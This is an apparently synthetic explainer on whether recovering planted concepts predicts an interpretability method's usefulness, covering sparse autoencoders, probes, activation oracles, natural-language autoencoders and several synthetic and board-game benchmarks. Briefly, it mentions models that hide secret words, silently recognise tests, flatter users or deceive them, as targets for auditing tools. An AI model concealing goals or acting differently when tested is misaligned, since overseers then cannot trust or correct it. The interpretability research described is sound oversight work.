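# Does recovering planted concepts predict whether an interpretability method is useful for AI safety?

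## What is being predicted, and from what

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a trained neural network. It matters for AI safety because a tool that could read a language model's internal state might detect harmful requests, lies in the model's answers, or unintended goals learned in training, even when the model's text gives no sign of them.

Such tools are hard to check because nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses. Chanin (2026) points out in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that the field relies instead on proxy metrics, scores that stand in for a quality nobody can measure directly. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) add in *Would This Change Your Answer?* that the tools matter most where no other method can check the answer. One of their examples comes from Anthropic's safety testing of its Claude models, where investigators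 had no answer key when they looked for signs that a model had recognised a test without saying so.

Researchers can test an interpretability method by planting a concept, a bug or a secret behaviour in the data or the model, then checking whether the method finds it. What they planted is called the planted ground truth, and the recovery score measures how closely the method's result matches it. People want to know whether the method will help with a model in which nobody planted anything, and inferring that from a recovery score requires separate evidence.

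### Activations, features and superposition

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, the model represents each token as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers called activations. Individual activations are hard to interpret because each position in the list tends to respond to several unrelated things.

Most work therefore looks for concepts in directions, that is, in patterns across the whole list. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review with 29 authors, split this "linear representation hypothesis" into two claims: combining concepts amounts to adding their vectors, and the intensity of a concept is the length of its vector. An activation $a$ then has the form

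$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i d_i + b$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ (a feature being a concept the model represents), $c_i$ is how strongly that feature is present, and $b$ is a constant offset. For any one token nearly all the $c_i$ are zero. The weak version of the hypothesis, that some concepts work this way, has decent support. The strong version, that all of them do, is false for some models.

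The number of features $N$ can be larger than the number of dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to each other, but it has room for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. The overlaps do little harm as long as few features are active at once. The synthetic benchmark in *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) packs 16,384 features into 768 dimensions. Older techniques such as principal component analysis cannot separate all of these features, because they never return more directions than there are dimensions.

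### The tools

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo superposition without any labels. It is a small network with two parts. The encoder turns an activation into a longer list $f$ of "latents", and the decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$f = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets low values to zero, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that belongs to one latent. Training minimises

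$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert a - \hat a \rVert_2^2 + \lambda S$$

where $S$ is a penalty on active latents, in the standard version the sum of their absolute values. Some newer designs drop the penalty and simply keep the $k$ largest latents. Nothing in this loss mentions concepts. The hope is that the most economical description of an activation is also the one the model uses, and planted features give a way of testing that hope.

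A linear probe is much simpler. Someone labels examples (harmful and harmless requests, say) and fits a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot a + b)}}$$

comes out near 1 for the harmful ones and near 0 for the rest. A probe finds only what somebody thought to look for, whereas an SAE might turn up a concept nobody had in mind. It can also latch on to a pattern that goes along with the concept but plays no part in what the model does, a weakness that Sharkey and colleagues stress.

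Steering changes the activations, whereas a probe only reads them. It replaces an activation $a$ with $a + \alpha v$, where $v$ is a direction and $\alpha$ a strength. Commonly, $v$ is the average activation on texts with some property minus the average on matched texts without it. If the output changes in the expected way, the direction has at least some causal role.

Two newer tools give their results in words. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In the version that Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained, the prompt consists of a layer number, a row of placeholder tokens and a question, for example whether the text expresses a positive sentiment. After the oracle's second layer, the activation $h$ at each placeholder receives one of the activations $v$ under study,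 rescaled to the same length:

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The oracle learns to use this input from about a million training examples. Some are questions about the standing instructions a model was following in a conversation, such as an order to talk like a pirate. Others are yes/no questions made from seven existing classification datasets. The rest need no labels, because the oracle gets the activations of up to 20 consecutive tokens and must predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after them. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted only a small set of added weights, so training took about 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters.

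All these answer keys come from text the researchers already had, so the oracle can reconstruct that text from the activations and answer as any reader of it could. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) calls this text inversion and treats it as a confound in nearly every evaluation. The paper also tries to reduce hallucination and vagueness. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites safety tests in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. Bauer and colleagues gained most from improving the questions. They split a model's written reasoning in two and asked about the second half while supplying activations from the first. They also supplied activations from five neighbouring layers, trained partly on the model's own output, and doubled the strength of the injected vector. The chance-adjusted score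 on their own test suite rose from 0.244 to 0.435, though they call the gains in capability marginal and report that the oracles still hallucinate frequently. A later oracle, described in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), receives activations from every layer, and more than a third of its training data concerns what the model has inferred about its user.

A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) does without question-and-answer data. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start from two copies of the model they want to interpret. One copy, the verbaliser, turns an activation $h$ into a short text $z$. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the text and turns it back into an activation. The pair trains to make the two activations match:

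$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. Untrained copies produce nonsense, so there is a warm-up in which both learn from summaries of text passages written by Claude Opus 4.5. Reinforcement learning follows. The verbaliser samples several descriptions of each activation and earns more reward the smaller the reconstruction error, while the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The measure of progress is the fraction of variance explained,

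$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert_2^2}$$

which is 0 for always guessing the average activation $\bar h$ and 1 for perfect reconstruction. The warm-up typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4 and full training 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, and each activation then costs some 500 tokens of description.

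An NLA can also be used to steer a model. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description of its activations at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. The steering worked about half the time, with the line ending in "mouse" or "house". This is fair evidence that the description captured something the model was using. However, the loss rewards accurate reconstruction, not true descriptions, and the descriptions contain false claims about the input text at a substantial rate that stays roughly flat through training.

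### Where researchers plant the answer

The most controlled option uses no language model. Researchers choose the directions $d_i$ and how often each feature occurs, then generate synthetic activations from the sum given above. They therefore know exactly which features are present in each activation and how strongly.

A second place to plant a concept is the training data. Researchers can mislabel a known share of the examples and test whether a method finds the bad labels, or they can train a classifier on data in which every doctor is a man and test whether the method points to gender. They know which flaw they introduced, but not how the network has stored it or whether it has learned it at all.

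The third is the behaviour of a full language model. Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on, among others, 20 models that had each learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. Such models, deliberately given a known unwanted behaviour, are called model organisms. They are the usual targets in auditing games, where investigators try to find the behaviour without having been told what it is. The answer key describes what the model does but not the mechanism behind it.

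So there is a trade-off between realism and precision in planted tests. The tests also differ in which tools they can evaluate, so no single one can rank all the tools described above. Synthetic activations have no words attached to them, which is why Chanin had to leave two of six standard SAE benchmarks out of a synthetic test. Activation oracles and NLAs are hard to test this way for the same reason, because their whole output is words.

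### Predictive validity

In psychology, a test has predictive validity when its scores track a later outcome, as entrance exam scores should track grades. If a test of recovering planted concepts has predictive validity, methods that score higher on it should also do better on the real task. Checking this requires comparing several methods, because even if one SAE recovers most planted features and helps catch lies, a worse SAE might have helped just as much.

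The natural statistic is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings and ignores the size of the gaps:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of methods and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of method $i$. It is 1 when the orderings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. (In this form it assumes no ties.) Take five invented methods:

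| Method | Rank on planted test | Rank on real task | $d$ | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so $\rho = 1 - 24/120 = 0.8$. Five methods can be ordered in 120 ways, all equally likely if the planted test carried no information. Eight of these orders have a correlation of 0.8 or higher with the planted order, and eight have −0.8 or lower, so chance alone would give a correlation this strong, in one direction or the other, 13% of the time. For a single swap of neighbours ($\rho = 0.9$), the probability is still 8%. Only perfect agreement or perfect reversal, 2 orders in 120, falls below the conventional 5% threshold, and with four methods even those do not.

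How many methods would be enough? A standard approximation for a two-sided test at the 5% level, with an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation $\rho$, is

$$n \approx \left( \frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\operatorname{artanh} \rho} \right)^2 + 3$$

The formula gives about 85 methods for a true correlation of 0.3, about 29 for 0.5, and about 13 for 0.7. It is for ordinary correlations. Rank correlations are slightly noisier, which raises the figures to about 90, 31 and 14.

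Studies of real usefulness compare far fewer methods than that. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues compared three tools on naturally occurring behaviour. Adding test questions would make each tool's score more precise, but the sample size that matters here is the number of methods, which would still be three. Chanin compared 35 SAEs and found rank correlations with the planted truth that ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, depending on the benchmark settings. But the 35 were five designs at seven sparsity levels each, so they were hardly 35 independent cases. Both sides of that comparison were also synthetic, so it shows whether a benchmark tracks planted features, but not whether recovering planted features predicts anything about a real task.

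Rankings also shift with the choice of score, because the same tool can look useless on one score and fairly good on another. On a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), Bauer and colleagues found that an activation oracle had an accuracy of 0.50, no better than a coin toss. The oracle was answering "No" by default. But when cases were ranked by how strongly the oracle favored "Yes" over "No", a sycophantic case came above a non-sycophantic one 83% of the time.

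A related question is whether training a single method more on the proxy brings more of what one wants. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) followed NLAs through 500 rounds of reinforcement learning. Every evaluation improved dramatically in the first 100 rounds. After that, the reconstruction score kept rising, but the NLAs got worse at revealing how a model had worked out a maths answer and at placing a book in its historical period. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the descriptions may drop information useful to an auditor in favour of details that help reconstruction more.

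A more modest defence of planted tests does not need a high correlation. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a "controlled lower-bound test" because an SAE that fails on data built to satisfy the linear representation hypothesis is unlikely to work on a real model, where the hypothesis may not hold. On this view, the test can rule out bad methods, but passing it does not show that a method will work on real models. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the synthetic data is easier in every respect that matters. If the data has more superposition than real models do, or an unrealistic pattern of overlap, a method could fail on it and still work in practice.

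### Recovery, uplift and the cheaper rival

An interpretability method can work in three senses, which Sharkey and colleagues distinguish in their list of ways to validate an interpretation. It can recover a known ground truth. It can help someone reach a practical goal, and this help is measured as uplift, the improvement over the same investigator working without the method. It can also reach that goal better than the alternatives do, which Sharkey and colleagues consider the highest standard, provided that the baselines are fair and nobody has hand-picked the tasks.

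A method can do well on recovery tasks without being shown to be useful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their NLAs on five tasks with known answers and found that scores improved over training. But they note that a language model given the full input text would probably do well on all five. The tasks are good for comparing NLAs with each other, but they weren't meant to show that NLAs are needed.

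A tool can also give uplift without being superior to the alternatives. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, to guess facts about a writer, such as the native language behind an English essay. For almost every phrasing of the question, the model did better when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the essay, so the NLA gave uplift. But Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model, was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B from the text alone. An investigator who can use the stronger model therefore has much less to gain from the NLA.

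The result can also depend on how the comparison is set up. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why a model was about to backtrack in its reasoning. The oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when given the activation of one token and 2.10 when given those of the last 50. The baseline was to show the original model the text and ask it the same question, and the oracle beat that baseline only when given the 50 tokens.

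## How concepts are planted in synthetic data and how recovery is scored

Synthetic tests of SAEs used to be hard to compare because papers tended to build their own, and some were small, with fewer than ten features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench-16k, which has 16,384 features, as a common standard. It generates new data rather than supplying a fixed dataset. One H100 processor produces about 300,000 activations per second, so 100 million take roughly five minutes. Anyone can download it with the standard settings, or change them to test their effects.

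### Making one synthetic activation

The generator first creates a direction for each feature by drawing 768 random normal numbers and scaling the resulting vector to length 1. A short optimisation then pushes the directions as far apart as the crowded space allows. On average, a feature still has a cosine of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The directions then stay fixed, and the steps below are repeated for each activation.

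Feature $i$ has a target probability $p_i$ of being present, or "firing". The probabilities follow Zipf's law, the pattern by which a few words in a language are very common and most are rare. They fall roughly as $1/\sqrt{i}$, from 40% for the commonest feature to 0.05% for the rarest. To decide which features fire, the generator draws a normally distributed number $g_i$ for each and compares it with a threshold:

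$$z_i = 1 \ \text{ if } \ g_i > \Phi^{-1}(1 - p_i), \ \text{ otherwise } \ z_i = 0$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A feature with a probability of 40% needs a $g_i$ above 0.25, and one with a probability of 0.05% needs one above 3.29.

The $g_i$ are correlated so that some features tend to fire together. Each $g_i$ is a weighted sum of 25 random factors shared by all features, plus its own noise. With the standard settings, the shared factors account for about a quarter of the variance of each $g_i$. But the weights have random signs, so the correlation between any two features is typically only about 0.05, positive or negative.

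The 128 trees impose a much stronger dependence. Each root has four children, and branching continues the same way for three levels below the root, which makes 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 features per tree and 10,880 in all. The other 5,504 features stand alone. A child can fire only if its parent does, just as anything that is a golden retriever is also a dog. Siblings exclude each other, so if several would fire, the generator keeps one at random. Both rules make children fire less often than intended, so the generator raises their probabilities beforehand to compensate. If a parent fires 20% of the time and its child is meant to fire 5% of the time, the generator draws the child with a probability of at least 25%. About 34 features fire in an average activation.

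A firing feature also needs a strength, which comes from a rectified Gaussian, a normal distribution with negative values set to zero:

$$c_i = z_i \cdot \max(0,\ \mu_i + \sigma_i \varepsilon_i)$$

The mean $\mu_i$ ranges from 5 for common features to 4 for rare ones, the spread $\sigma_i$ varies by feature, and $\varepsilon_i$ is standard normal noise. The generator also scales a child feature's strength by its parent's, so "golden retriever" activates more strongly when "dog" does.

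The last step computes the sum from the linear representation hypothesis, $a = \sum_i c_i d_i + b$, where $b$ is a small constant offset. The resulting vectors have an average length of 28, like the activations in layer 10 of Pythia-160m, a small open language model. The SAE is trained only on $a$, but the evaluation can also use the directions $d_i$ and the record of which concepts fired.

### Three scores

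Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training SAEs with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because they expect a real language model to have more features than any SAE has latents.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) compares directions. Let $w_j$ be the decoder direction of latent $j$, scaled to length 1. A standard procedure, the Hungarian algorithm, pairs latents with features so that no latent or feature appears twice and the total absolute cosine is as large as possible. The score is the average over the pairs:

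$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{paired}} \lvert w_j \cdot d_i \rvert$$

where $L$ is the number of latents and $N$ the number of features. With 4,096 latents there are only 4,096 pairs, so an SAE could score a perfect 1 and still miss three quarters of the features. The bottom of the scale isn't 0 either, since a random direction has a cosine of about 0.15 with the nearest planted feature.

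The F1 score is about firing. For each latent, the benchmark picks the feature with the closest direction and treats the latent as a yes/no detector for it. Precision $P$ is the share of the latent's firings in which the feature was present. Recall $R$ is the share of the feature's appearances in which the latent fired. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

and the benchmark averages this over all latents. Feature uniqueness, the third score, is the number of different features that are closest to at least one latent, divided by the number of latents. It drops when several latents crowd around the same feature.

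Suppose three features, A, B and C, have the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and an SAE has three latents with the decoder directions (1, 0, 0), (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Of 1,000 activations, 100 contain A, 50 others contain B, and 50 contain C.

| Latent | Cosine with A, B, C | Closest feature | Firings | Of these, with closest feature | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
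| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | A | 80 | 80 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.8, 0.6, 0 | A | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1 | C | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The best pairing matches A with latent 1, B with latent 2 and C with latent 3, so the MCC is (1 + 0.6 + 1)/3 = 0.87. The mean F1 is 0.73. Uniqueness is 2/3, because no latent is closest to B.

The MCC calculation pairs latent 2 with B, but the F1 calculation treats it as a detector of A. If the latent's other 50 firings were exactly the 50 activations with B, its F1 as a detector of B would be 0.67, but the benchmark would still report 0.50.

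Other synthetic tests score recovery differently. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the MCC with a rule that Korznikov and colleagues use, which counts a planted direction as recovered if any latent has a cosine above 0.8 with it. By that rule, the SAE in the table recovers two of the three features. A "recovery rate" therefore means little unless you know the matching rule.

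### A correct direction can be a poor detector

An SAE gets a higher MCC when it recovers a feature's direction more accurately. But if other features overlap with that direction, projecting activations onto it may be a poor way to measure the feature.

Suppose the target feature has the direction $d = (1, 0)$ and adds a signal of 1 when present. An interfering feature has the direction $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ and a strength that varies with a standard deviation of 2. There is also a little noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in every direction. A linear detector projects the activation onto some direction $r$ of length 1 and compares the result with a threshold. How well it can work depends on the gap between the two class averages (target present and target absent), measured in standard deviations:

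$$\text{separation} = \frac{\lvert r \cdot d \rvert}{\sqrt{(2\, r \cdot u)^2 + 0.1^2}}$$

Reading along the true direction gives a separation of $1/\sqrt{1.2^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.83$. Reading along $r = (0.8, -0.6)$, whose cosine with the true direction is $r \cdot d = 0.8$, loses a fifth of the signal but removes the interference, since $r \cdot u = 0.48 - 0.48 = 0$. The separation is then $0.8/0.1 = 8$. With normal distributions and a threshold halfway between the averages, the true direction misclassifies about 34% of cases, while $r$ misclassifies about 3 in 100,000.

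The general rule for the best linear detector, when both classes vary in the same way around their averages, is

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1} (\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

where $\mu_1 - \mu_0$ is the difference between the averages with and without the feature, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations within each class. Multiplying by the inverse covariance turns the detector away from directions in which other things vary a lot. In the example the rule gives (0.801, −0.598), almost exactly the second detector. When thousands of features overlap, no direction can avoid all of them, and the rule finds the best compromise.

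Neuroscientists ran into this problem when they tried to interpret decoders of brain activity. A decoder's weights often land on places with no relevant signal, simply to cancel noise that those places share with others, as *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* explains. Haufe and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2014. They distinguished the filter, which extracts a signal, from the pattern, which describes how the signal appears in the data, and showed how to get from one to the other. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* gives their formula as

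$$A = \Sigma_x\, W\, \Sigma_{\hat s}^{-1}$$

where $W$ holds the filters, $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance of the recorded data and $\Sigma_{\hat s}$ that of the filters' outputs. Applied to the best detector in the example, it gives back a multiple of (1, 0), the planted direction.

In an SAE, the encoder does the filter's job and the decoder holds the patterns. Their weights are separate, so a latent may well learn to read along (0.8, −0.6) and write along (1, 0). The MCC uses only the decoder, so an SAE with a perfect MCC can still detect concepts poorly. The F1 score does depend on how well the SAE detects them. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the strength of each feature more variable, the MCC rose and the F1 fell for every SAE design. They also trained supervised probes on the 4,096 most common features and got a mean F1 of 0.974, against about 0.88 for the best SAE, so the activations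 contain enough information for much better detection.

The MCC is the more natural score for predicting how well an SAE will work for steering, because steering adds a direction to the activations. For detecting harmful requests or lies, the F1 is more relevant. Shi and colleagues report that the two kinds of score peak at different numbers of active latents, so anyone who wants a single SAE for both uses may have to compromise.

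### Board games

Synthetic activations come from a formula, whereas a board-game model is a real trained network. Researchers still have an answer key for it, because the rules determine the state of the board after every move. Li and colleagues trained such a model on Othello for *Emergent World Representations* (2022). They chose Othello because its rules are simpler than those of chess but it has far too many possible move sequences to memorise. They gave the model 20 million lists of random legal moves and never showed it a board. Probes later showed that it kept track of the board anyway, so strictly speaking the researchers planted the game rather than the board state.

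Karvonen, Wright and colleagues turned this into a test of SAEs in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024). They used the Othello model and a chess model of the same size. The chess model was trained on 16 million human games and makes legal moves 99.8% of the time. Their answer key for chess has 768 entries, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares. A second list contains strategic facts, such as whether the player to move has a fork.

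Two scores measure recovery. Coverage is the F1 of the best single latent for detecting each property, averaged over the properties. Board reconstruction combines latents. It uses 1,000 games to list, for each property, every latent that detects it with at least 95% precision. On another 1,000 games, it predicts a property whenever any latent on that property's list fires, then computes the F1 of the resulting board.

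| | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best SAE, network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Best SAE, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The SAEs found something the network had learned, since they scored very low on a network with random weights. Reconstruction is much higher than coverage because many latents represent combinations, such as a white pawn on e4 with a white knight on f3. Such a latent is precise for both pieces but misses most positions that contain only one of them. The probes can read nearly all of the board from the activations, and the SAEs fall well short of that, at least on coverage.

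The board properties used for scoring had to be chosen carefully, because some can be predicted from the game text alone. An SAE trained on the chess model's first layer, which holds very little board information, at first reached a reconstruction score of 0.52. Early in a game, most pieces are still on their starting squares, so a token's position in the text is enough to guess much of the board. When Karvonen and colleagues excluded pieces on their starting squares, the score fell to 0.01. Some strategic properties have the same problem. For example, probes predicted castling rights with an F1 of 0.89 even on a network with random weights, since castling appears directly in the notation.

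The opposite problem is a property that the network may not represent at all. For forks, the probe reached only 0.68 and the best single latent 0.38, so the latent's low score shouldn't be blamed entirely on the SAE. Karvonen and colleagues found that probes stayed below 0.95 on 6 of the 15 properties they compared, which they take as a sign that the network doesn't represent those properties linearly.

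Karvonen and colleagues' scores showed differences that did not appear in the usual proxy metrics. SAEs with 8,192 latents recovered more of the board than SAEs with 4,096, although the two sizes looked equally good on the proxies. But Karvonen and colleagues say they measured how well SAEs capture a network's representations, not what anyone could do with the latents afterwards.

### Supervised dictionaries

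Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, came closer to testing practical use by checking whether latents can change a language model's answer in a chosen way. They used GPT-2 Small and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier work had traced how the model does this using three facts: which name appears once, which appears twice, and which comes first.

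Makelov and colleagues gave every value of each fact its own vector. For the name Mary in the role of the recipient (IO, for indirect object), the vector is the average activation over sentences where Mary has that role, minus the average over all sentences:

$$u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{IO} = \text{Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a]$$

An activation is then approximately the overall average plus three such vectors. Subtracting Mary's vector and adding Anna's should make the model treat Anna as the recipient. The edit counts as accurate if the model predicts the same next word as it does with the activation from a sentence that has Anna in Mary's place. This supervised dictionary is the standard for judging SAEs, which have to make the same change by removing one latent and adding another.

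An SAE can pass the test without containing the same directions, so the test avoids some of the problems with matching scores. But an SAE with a separate latent for every combination of two names and an order could make any edit by swapping one latent for another, without having separated the three facts. To guard against this, Makelov and colleagues also measured how much of the original activation each edit removed.

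The results depended on the type of SAE and even more on its training data. Standard SAEs trained only on sentences of this one kind reconstructed the activations well enough for the model to do the task, but they were much worse at editing than the supervised dictionary. Two newer designs trained on the same sentences were competitive with the supervised dictionary. They did better when the procedure could choose whichever latents worked than when it had to choose them by what they appeared to mean. Standard SAEs trained on general web text, which are closer to what an investigator would have, did worse on both reconstruction and editing. The success of the newer designs is good evidence that SAEs can separate concepts in a real language model, but it comes from a narrow task with fill-in-the-blank sentences.

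### Compiled and constrained circuits

The board-game and name tests have an answer key for concepts, but not for the circuit, the mechanism that specifies which parts of the network compute what. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) provides a key for the circuit by generating the network's weights from a program instead of training them. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to a transformer's attention layers, which move information between tokens, and its feed-forward layers, which process each token separately.

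One program computes, at every position, what fraction of the tokens so far were "x". The compiler turns the program into a graph of operations and gives every variable its own dimensions in the activations. It then places each operation in a suitable layer and fills in the weights. In the resulting network, a feed-forward layer marks each token as "x" or not, and the next attention layer averages the marks. The activations have 14 dimensions: 12 describe the input and two hold the program's variables.

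Such a network is fully understood, but it is very different from a trained one. Most of its weights are zero, and there is no superposition because no two variables share a dimension. Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by using gradient descent to compress the activations into fewer dimensions. The program above still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. A compressed sorting program also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. It seems to have switched to a different encoding of each token's target position. As a result, the ground truth no longer described the network exactly.

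Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained networks to implement a program using a known circuit. During training they ran the network on one input, replaced one component's activation with its activation on a second input, and penalised the network unless its output changed exactly as the program's would. With this penalty alone, components outside the circuit could still influence the output, so they also swapped those components' activations and penalised any resulting change. The benchmark contains 86 such networks, and their weights are distributed much like those of ordinary small transformers.

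On 16 of the networks, Gupta and colleagues compared five methods that search for circuits. A method called ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat Subnetwork Probing, which learns a mask over the network's components ($p \approx 0.0004$). A planted test should be good for separating methods like these, which an earlier comparison, mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, couldn't do. But the training had left the networks with very small gradients, and Gupta and colleagues suspect that this handicapped Subnetwork Probing and another method that relies on gradients. If so, part of ACDC's lead comes from the way they planted the circuits and might not carry over to ordinary networks. A third gradient-based method, which averages gradients over several steps, did about as well as ACDC, so small gradients can't be the whole explanation. The comparison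 left out SAEs because each network performs a single task and has too few features.

### What a failure rules out

Like SynthSAEBench, some tests of circuit-finding methods have been defended as a lower bound. Lindner and colleagues call their test a "minimum bar", and Gupta and colleagues argue that a method unable to find circuits in their small networks won't give faithful results in the largest language models. When an SAE does badly on a language model, the reason may be that the model doesn't store concepts as directions. SynthSAEBench stores them as directions by construction, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso still found that no SAE design recovers the features perfectly. They conclude that the SAEs and their training limit recovery.

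The synthetic data may have more superposition than large models do. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that its overlap of 0.15 between nearest neighbours is about what a billion features would produce in a model with 2,000 dimensions. They calculate that the overlap would stay below 0.1 in a model with 6,000 dimensions or more, even with ten trillion features. They also acknowledge that nobody knows the right number of features, or how strongly real features correlate.

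The result can also depend on the generator's assumptions. Matryoshka SAEs, whose first few latents must be able to reconstruct the activation on their own, score best on SynthSAEBench. That design suits data full of trees, since general concepts end up in the early latents. Shi and colleagues report a very different result on data from Korznikov and colleagues' generator, which has independent features and no trees. In one setting, a TopK SAE, which keeps only the largest latents, recovered 99.9% of the planted directions, while a Matryoshka SAE recovered 0.03%. On the board-game models, the Matryoshka design did no better or worse than others.

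Matryoshka SAEs lead on five of the eight metrics in SAEBench, a standard benchmark on real language models. A strict reading of the lower-bound argument would have ruled them out because of the 0.03% result, since both generators satisfy the linear representation hypothesis. The SAEBench metrics are only proxies, so the design may still be useless in practice. But its lead suggests that a bad score on planted features can reflect a mismatch with one generator rather than a general inability to find features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend their benchmark for quick prototyping and diagnosis, followed by tests of promising designs on language models.

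## What SAEs recover, and whether standard benchmarks notice

An SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the features that produced them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) showed this on synthetic data with 3,200 planted features in 100 dimensions. The features fired independently, about 20 at a time. Every SAE had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, which matched the synthetic data, whereas someone training an SAE on a real model would not know the right numbers.

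In the more realistic version of the data, the most common features fired in 6% of activations and the rarest in 3 out of a million. Three SAE designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, while a fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The 99.9% recovery that Shi and colleagues report for TopK comes from a simpler version where all features were equally common. In that version, BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features but still explained about 67% of the variance, so almost all of its reconstruction came from directions that matched no planted feature.

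TopK keeps a fixed number of latents for every activation. BatchTopK fixes only the average number over a batch, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's stricter limit allows fewer alternative solutions.

When feature frequencies varied, the SAEs recovered almost only the most common features. Rare features hardly affect the training loss. With the frequencies used here, the most common 8% of features produce about 55% of all firings, and the most common 43% produce about 99%. Missing rare features is a problem for safety work if the feature that matters, such as one for deceiving the user, is one of them.

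The test is harsh in how much its features overlap. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, a feature has a cosine of roughly 0.35 with its nearest neighbour, compared with 0.15 in SynthSAEBench.

### Results by design on SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs on their benchmark, with 15 to 45 active latents and five random seeds per setting. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 but reconstructed the activations poorly. JumpReLU and BatchTopK performed similarly to each other, and both were in the middle on recovery and reconstruction.

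Matching Pursuit SAEs showed the opposite pattern. They had the best reconstruction, so anyone choosing a design by reconstruction alone would have picked them, but their MCC and F1 were poor. This design has no separate encoder. It picks the latent that best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on what is left. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also varied the number of dimensions while keeping the number of features fixed. With fewer dimensions, the features were more crowded, and Matching Pursuit explained more variance but had worse MCC and F1. They conclude that its flexible search overfits the accidental overlaps between features.

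Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench. Their recovery score is the average cosine similarity between each planted feature and its closest latent.

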